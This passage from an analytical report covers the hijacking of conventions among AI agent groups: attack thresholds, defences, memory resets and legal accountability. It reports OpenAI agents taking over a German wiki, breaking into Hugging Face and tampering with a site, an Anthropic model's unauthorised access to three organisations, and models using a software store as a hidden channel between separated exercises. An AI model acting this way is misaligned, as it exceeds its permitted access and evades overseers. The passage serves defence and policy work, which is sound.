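Agents with less freedom to write also share fewer useful discoveries. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Peigné and others in which agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. Defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made the agents cooperate less efficiently.

### Mixing different models

Agents that run on copies of one model share its weaknesses, so Hammond and colleagues suggest using several models. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a minority large enough to change the convention among agents running one model may be too small to change it among agents running another.

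But if too few agents in a mixed group run on the resistant model, they can end up switching even though they would have kept the convention in a group of their own. Suppose agents on model X switch once 10 per cent of what they hear favours a new option, while agents on model Y switch only at 40 per cent. An attacker controls 12 agents in a group of 100 and uses them to promote the new option. If the other 88 all run on Y, none of them switches. If half of them run on X, those 44 switch, which brings support to 56 per cent, and then the Y agents switch too. If only 22 run on X, support stops at 34 per cent and the Y agents keep the old convention.

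Different models may also share biases. De Marzo and colleagues compared nine models across their opinion pairs and found that most had similar biases, especially models from the same family. An attacker who pushed in the shared direction would have an advantage with every model that shared the bias, and using two sizes of one model would add little diversity. The study did not test groups that mixed models, but Minegishi and colleagues did in their label game. The strongest model's label usually won, so an attacker might need to influence only that model.

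Mixing different models in a group can prevent agreement even without an attacker. The Yi agents kept one mixed group from agreeing, though the same resistance to change would have made them hard to hijack.

### Fixing key behaviour by rule

The best evidence for explicit rules comes from a variant of Magistrali and Shani's security task. The prompt told agents to keep an alert open if a required audit record was missing or if nobody had verified the data transfer. Single agents closed such alerts less than 0.2 per cent of the time. They closed alerts with complete and verified records about 97 per cent of the time, so the rule did not simply make them escalate everything.

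The rule mostly survived in groups of 12 with six committed agents. It also made predictions from tests on single agents more accurate. The researchers predicted that ordinary agents would close the alert 1.0 per cent of the time under a silent attack, and the observed rate was 1.1 per cent. Predictions from the same kind of test had been far less accurate for the borderline alert with complete logs.

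Attackers that gave arguments did more damage. In a system that handled 1,000 such alerts a day, they would raise the number of forbidden dismissals from about 11 to 49. All of this evidence comes from one rule and one small model.

An operator can enforce a rule in software instead of relying on the agents to obey it. For example, the software running the coding agents that could download a tool from either of two websites could block every site except the first. Each agent could then download the tool only from that site, whatever the other agents did. But anyone who took over the approved site would reach every agent at once, without having to change a convention.

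Rules also make it harder to correct a mistake. If a rule required the purchasing agents in the previous section to write dates without a time zone, no number of advocates could get them to switch to the better format. And someone has to recognise in advance that a choice needs a rule. A file name or a download site can seem too trivial for one until an attacker targets it.

### Resetting memory after an attack

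If an attack has already succeeded, an operator could remove the attackers and clear the remaining agents' memories. None of the experiments tested this directly. In Magistrali and Shani's experiments, the groups of agents returned close to normal on average once the attackers were gone, but the researchers never cleared the ordinary agents' memories.

Clearing private memory would have had no effect on De Marzo and colleagues' agents, which had no such memory. It would have had little effect on the names and wordings on the wiki, because they survived on its pages. An operator therefore has to reset what the agents read from one another, and enough of it at once.

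The magnet equation can be used to estimate how many agents an operator must change to undo an attack. In the earlier example of a large population with a conformity strength of 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards B, suppose an attack has left 96 per cent of the agents on A. The population will return to B only if that share falls below about 60 per cent. If the operator can set agents' positions directly to B, it has to change about 38 per cent of them at once. If it can only give agents a fresh start, after which 40 per cent of them choose A, it has to reset nearly two-thirds. With a smaller reset, the rest of the population would draw the reset agents back to A.

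A complete reset is risky because the group has to form a convention again from scratch. In a small group, a few early successes can decide the result, so an attacker who was still present could win more easily than the first time. Even without an attacker, a large group would tend towards the option the model is biased towards, which might not be the group's previous convention. The operator could avoid both problems by removing the attackers first and then restoring the old messages and memories, if it had saved a copy before the attack began.

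### Why resistance costs coordination

Agents can keep a convention only if they respond to one another, and an attacker can use that same responsiveness to change it. De Marzo and colleagues make this point about their opinion groups, and the magnet equation describes the trade-off. The next table applies the equation to a very large population with no bias towards either option.

| Conformity strength (β) | Share of agents on the majority option once settled | Committed share needed to overturn it | After the committed agents leave |
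|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50%, so there is no convention | No tipping point | The population returns to an even split |
| 1.5 | 93% | 9% | The change lasts |
| 2 | 98% | 16% | The change lasts |
| 3 | 99.7% | 24% | The change lasts |

Below a strength of 1, no attack can cause a lasting change, but the agents can't sustain their own agreements either. Above 1, agreements last, including those an attacker causes.

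One compromise is to let each agent rely partly on its own judgement. Magistrali and Shani tried averaging an agent's decision with the one it would have made without memory of its peers. In a preliminary check on fixed histories, this made agents less likely to follow a majority of supposed experts and did not notably increase mistakes where an explicit rule gave the right answer.

That safeguard works when the agent has evidence to judge. When the options are arbitrary, the agent's own judgement is random, and so is half of every decision. At a conformity strength of 3, the share of agents on the majority option would fall from 99.7 to about 71 per cent. At a strength of 2, the convention would disappear.

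An operator can reduce the conflict by letting agents follow one another freely on names and formats, but requiring them to rely on evidence or a fixed rule when they approve a payment or close a security alert. The two kinds of decision sometimes overlap, though. For example, the agents' phrase "clean null" became a result code in a grading tool.

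## Who should be allowed to steer AI conventions, and who must answer for them?

Nobody has a clear legal duty to answer for the conventions that AI agents form among themselves. The company that runs the agents is usually best placed to take on that duty, because it can see what they do and stop them. But the company is a poor judge of which conventions agents ought to have when its choice would harm other people. Current law mostly deals with one model or one company at a time. The official inquiries into OpenAI's agents are mainly about how the company contained them and what it told the public.

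### Why is it hard to say who is responsible?

If a group's agreement on the letter M had somehow hurt someone, the model's developers and the researchers who wrote the prompt could all say, truthfully as far as anyone knows, that they had not chosen M.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when people do push a convention. Ten committed agents were enough to overturn M in a group of 24 Llama-3.1 agents. Suppose 12 people, acting separately, had each added one. A common legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. None of the 12 caused the switch by that test, because the other 11 agents would have been enough. Courts have ways around this problem, for instance when several factories pollute one river, but they first need to know who the contributors were.

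How well a developer could have predicted a convention depends partly on the size of the group. Luck often decides which word a small group adopts, but a developer could have found out in advance which word a large enough group would adopt. "Nobody chose it" is therefore a better excuse for a small group's convention than for a large one's.

The wiki is one of the easier cases. OpenAI ran the test and could apparently shut the agents down, so it matters little which agent left the first message. Moltbook is harder, because the site's operator, the agents' owners and the model developers each control only part of what happens. If a harmful convention spread there, whoever promoted it would be the first to blame. But an owner who ignored what their agent was doing, or an operator who did nothing after a warning, would share the blame.

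### Who can see a convention, and who can change it?

The next table compares five candidates for authority over conventions.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Training, and the agents they run themselves | The leanings of every agent that uses the model | Owners, customers, regulators and courts |
| Platform operators | Messages and accounts on their own platform | Who may post, who meets whom and what agents see | Owners, users and courts |
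| Standards bodies | What their members report | Published formats, which others are often free to ignore | Mainly their members |
| Regulators | What they can compel companies to hand over | Legal duties and penalties | Elected governments and courts |
| The affected public | Public posts and visible harm | Little directly, except through votes, complaints and lawsuits | No one in particular |

DseWiki's moderator could read every message and delete any page but could not reach the agents, whereas OpenAI could. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a group of volunteers that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. One volunteer had his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the wiki data, so the conventions helped reveal the agents. But the volunteers could not tell who was running most of the agents they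 found, and outsiders had not confirmed many of their findings.

Standards bodies are well suited to setting names and message formats, where any sensible choice works as long as everyone makes the same one. But they would struggle to keep up with agents that settle on a convention within a few rounds. Regulators can demand evidence but may not know how to use it. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and examine the systems involved.

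No candidate meets every requirement for steering AI conventions, so it makes sense to divide the job. Developers and operators can reasonably settle technical conventions that are easy to reverse. When a convention affects who pays more or who bears a risk, the final decision should belong to a body that the people affected can vote out or take to court. Whoever runs the agents would still have to answer for what the agents do.

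### What does the law require?

The EU AI Act mainly places duties on the providers and users of particular models and systems. Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as death, serious harm to health or property, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an attacker captured a convention, that would count as a serious incident only once it led to one of these results.

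The Act requires a report "without undue delay", though Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident has to be. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets specific deadlines, which The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

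Two provisions come closer to covering groups. The code lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems among the traits developers should consider when assessing a model. For high-risk uses such as hiring, Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But each provider examines its own product. If purchasing agents from three companies settled on a harmful way of trading, all three companies could pass their assessments, and the Act does not appear to require anyone to assess the group.

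It is also uncertain whether the Act covers tests like OpenAI's. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents on the wiki were taking a test, yet they wrote on a real website. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

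In the United States, no law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, has narrow reporting requirements. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The wiki caused no known injuries, and the agents using it mostly swapped answers and tips.

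The federal Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, but courts do not treat matching prices alone as proof of an agreement. Two pricing agents that settled on a price of $10 without exchanging a message might therefore break no rule, although their customers would pay as much as a cartel would charge.

Several proposals would give governments more power. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes two bills in Congress. The Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bill from six House members of both parties would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California legislators were advancing a bill on independent verification organisations in early September. Auditors would need to test populations of agents as well as single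 models to catch harmful conventions.

### Where do the official inquiries stand?

The European Commission announced on 7 September that it was investigating the wiki incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not tell reporters when it received the report, so outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI sent it before the researchers published theirs.

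In October, the Commission disclosed that its AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had already received documents that the companies volunteered, but judged them insufficient. The summary does not link the requests to the wiki, and the Commission does not seem to have published any findings about the wiki.

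Two US senators have also questioned OpenAI. Blumenthal (2026) asked the company to list, by 24 September, every website its agents had used to coordinate and to give the date it first learned of them. According to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Josh Hawley opened a Senate subcommittee inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Neither senator appears to have published any answers.

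California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about the safety of its testing. Both claims rest on general laws that could apply to any business. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, surrender profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the suit is mainly about Hugging Face, but that the state also lists DseWiki among earlier incidents.

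Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts this reasoning, nobody will need to work out which agent started the message board or whether any person wanted the attack. The argument would be much weaker against a developer whose model was one of several in a population that others ran.

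OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that is true, it suggests that an industry-wide rule would achieve more than a judgment against one company, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and California's account is still an allegation.

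### Should OpenAI have told the public about the wiki?

Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the activity on the wiki. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people familiar with the matter told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said that a report on the Hugging Face attack would not have covered the wiki.

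OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident and said that it had treated it as misalignment, similar to cases it had already published, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such things. There is some reason to treat the incident differently from the one at Hugging Face, where agents broke into another company's systems, because most of the agents on the wiki used a page that anyone could edit. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator spent part of June deleting the agents' pages. Seetharaman and Satter add that the agents had tried to tamper with the website itself. One outside expert called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI did not.

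Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who published the record, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. Earlier disclosure would have helped other website owners look for the same names and phrases on their pages.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

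Two of the six cases involved agents that shared information, so the framework can cover group behaviour. In one case, models used an internal software store as a message board between training exercises that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. But OpenAI decides what counts as a case and which deadline applies. The wiki affected another organisation's website, so OpenAI might well have put it on the slowest track.

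On 28 July, more than five weeks before the wiki became public, METR called for independent investigations in response to the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or closely review inquiries into the most serious incidents. It wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also wants investigators to find out whether different copies of a model colluded. That is a narrower question than whether they shared a convention, because agents can copy "R4" from a page without colluding.

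METR's investigation in August fell short of this. OpenAI set the terms, and the review covered roughly one week, leaving out a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access and so has a reason not to press too hard. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. That addresses concerns about censorship, but not Krueger's concern about what investigators choose to ask for. An agency with the power to demand evidence would not have to stay on good terms with the company to get it.

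### What would a report of a captured convention need to contain?

Public records of AI incidents are not yet much help. The OECD keeps a database of them, and its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* lists the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the system's task, but has no field for how agents influenced one another. A second entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), covers the same episode but dates its start to May 2023, three years too early. AI wrote both summaries.

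*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. This definition is a better starting point for conventions than the AI Act's list of results, because a company could report a captured convention before it caused harm. The next table lists suggested contents for the report.

| What to record | What it would help to show |
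|---|---|
| What the agents did before, and when they changed | Whether they switched at all |
| Which other options would have worked | Whether the shared habit was a convention or just the best choice |
| What each agent read before it acted | Whether agents copied one another or responded separately to the same task |
| Who promoted the new option, with accounts grouped by owner | Whether one person was behind an apparent majority |
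| Models, prompts, group size and contacts | Whether investigators can repeat the events |
| What happened after the promoters and their messages had gone | Whether the group recovered |
| Who gained and who lost | Whether the change was harmful |

In the case of the coding agents that switched to an attacker's download site, an ordinary security report would list the infected computers and the malicious file. It might advise the owners to block the site, which would help, but it would not explain why so many agents had gone there. If the logs showed that five new accounts with one owner had recommended the site just before the other agents began to use it, hijacking would be a much more likely explanation.

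Investigators could then test whether the group might have switched by itself. They could start 20 new groups on the original site, with the same models and prompts but no outsiders, and run them for as long as the real group had run. If none of the 20 switched, the chance of an unprompted switch would probably be below about 14 per cent. If half of them switched, the five accounts might have contributed little to the real group's switch.

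Such a report would contain a lot of private and commercial information, and details that could help another attacker. Under the EU code, reports go to the authorities, not the public. A short public version could still name the convention, the affected services and the warning signs, while the regulator kept the full logs.

### Is it legitimate to steer conventions at all?

Supporters of steering can point out that agents will form conventions anyway. Without guidance, the result depends on early luck, a model's accidental biases or whoever tries to influence it. A useful convention is also what economists call a public good. Once purchasing agents share a date format that includes the time zone, everyone who uses it benefits, and one more user takes nothing away from the rest. No single owner gains enough to pay for the switch, so someone has to organise it.

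An opponent can accept all this for date formats and still fear the power it creates. The methods that spread a format can also spread a political position, and most of the people affected would never notice. Chen and colleagues found that agents' habits can influence people too in mixed groups. Some populations keep a position after its promoters have left, so removing an official who abused this power might not undo the effects.

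Supporters of steering can reply that models influence conventions even when developers refuse to steer them. A model that leads large groups to settle on "his" instead of "her" does so whether or not its developer intended it, and people can at least challenge an open decision. This is a good reason to make developers measure and publish the biases their models show in groups, but a weaker reason to let them choose the outcome. Accidental biases are unlikely to favour the same interest on every question, but a developer could choose biases that do.

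That worry is greatest when a few companies supply the models for most agents. A developer could argue that central control lets it correct a dangerous convention everywhere at once, which no standards committee could do. But its mistakes could spread just as widely, and its competitors and customers might not be able to tell a safety correction from a change that favoured its own products. Emergency powers would be easier to defend if they expired after a short time unless an outside body renewed them.

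Steering everyone towards one convention also reduces diversity, which makes successful attacks less frequent but more widespread. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of capturing any given convention in a year. If four platforms share one convention, there is a 5 per cent chance that all four are affected. If each has its own and the attacks are independent, that chance drops to about one in 160,000, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to about 19 per cent. With separate conventions, agents also need converters to work across platforms. If all four platforms run on the same model, the attacks may not be independent, and separate conventions would then offer less protection.

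Diversity also lets people find out whether another convention works better. A regulator could protect that diversity by requiring platforms to exchange information in a common format while letting them choose their own internal conventions.

Before steering a convention that affects other people, an operator could publish what it wants to change, who is likely to gain or lose, when the steering will end and how it would reverse the result. It could also test the reversal on a copy of the population first. However, publishing the plan shows hijackers which conventions matter, and it doesn't settle whom the operator should consult. In the pricing example, the buyers would need a say, even though they don't take part in the convention.
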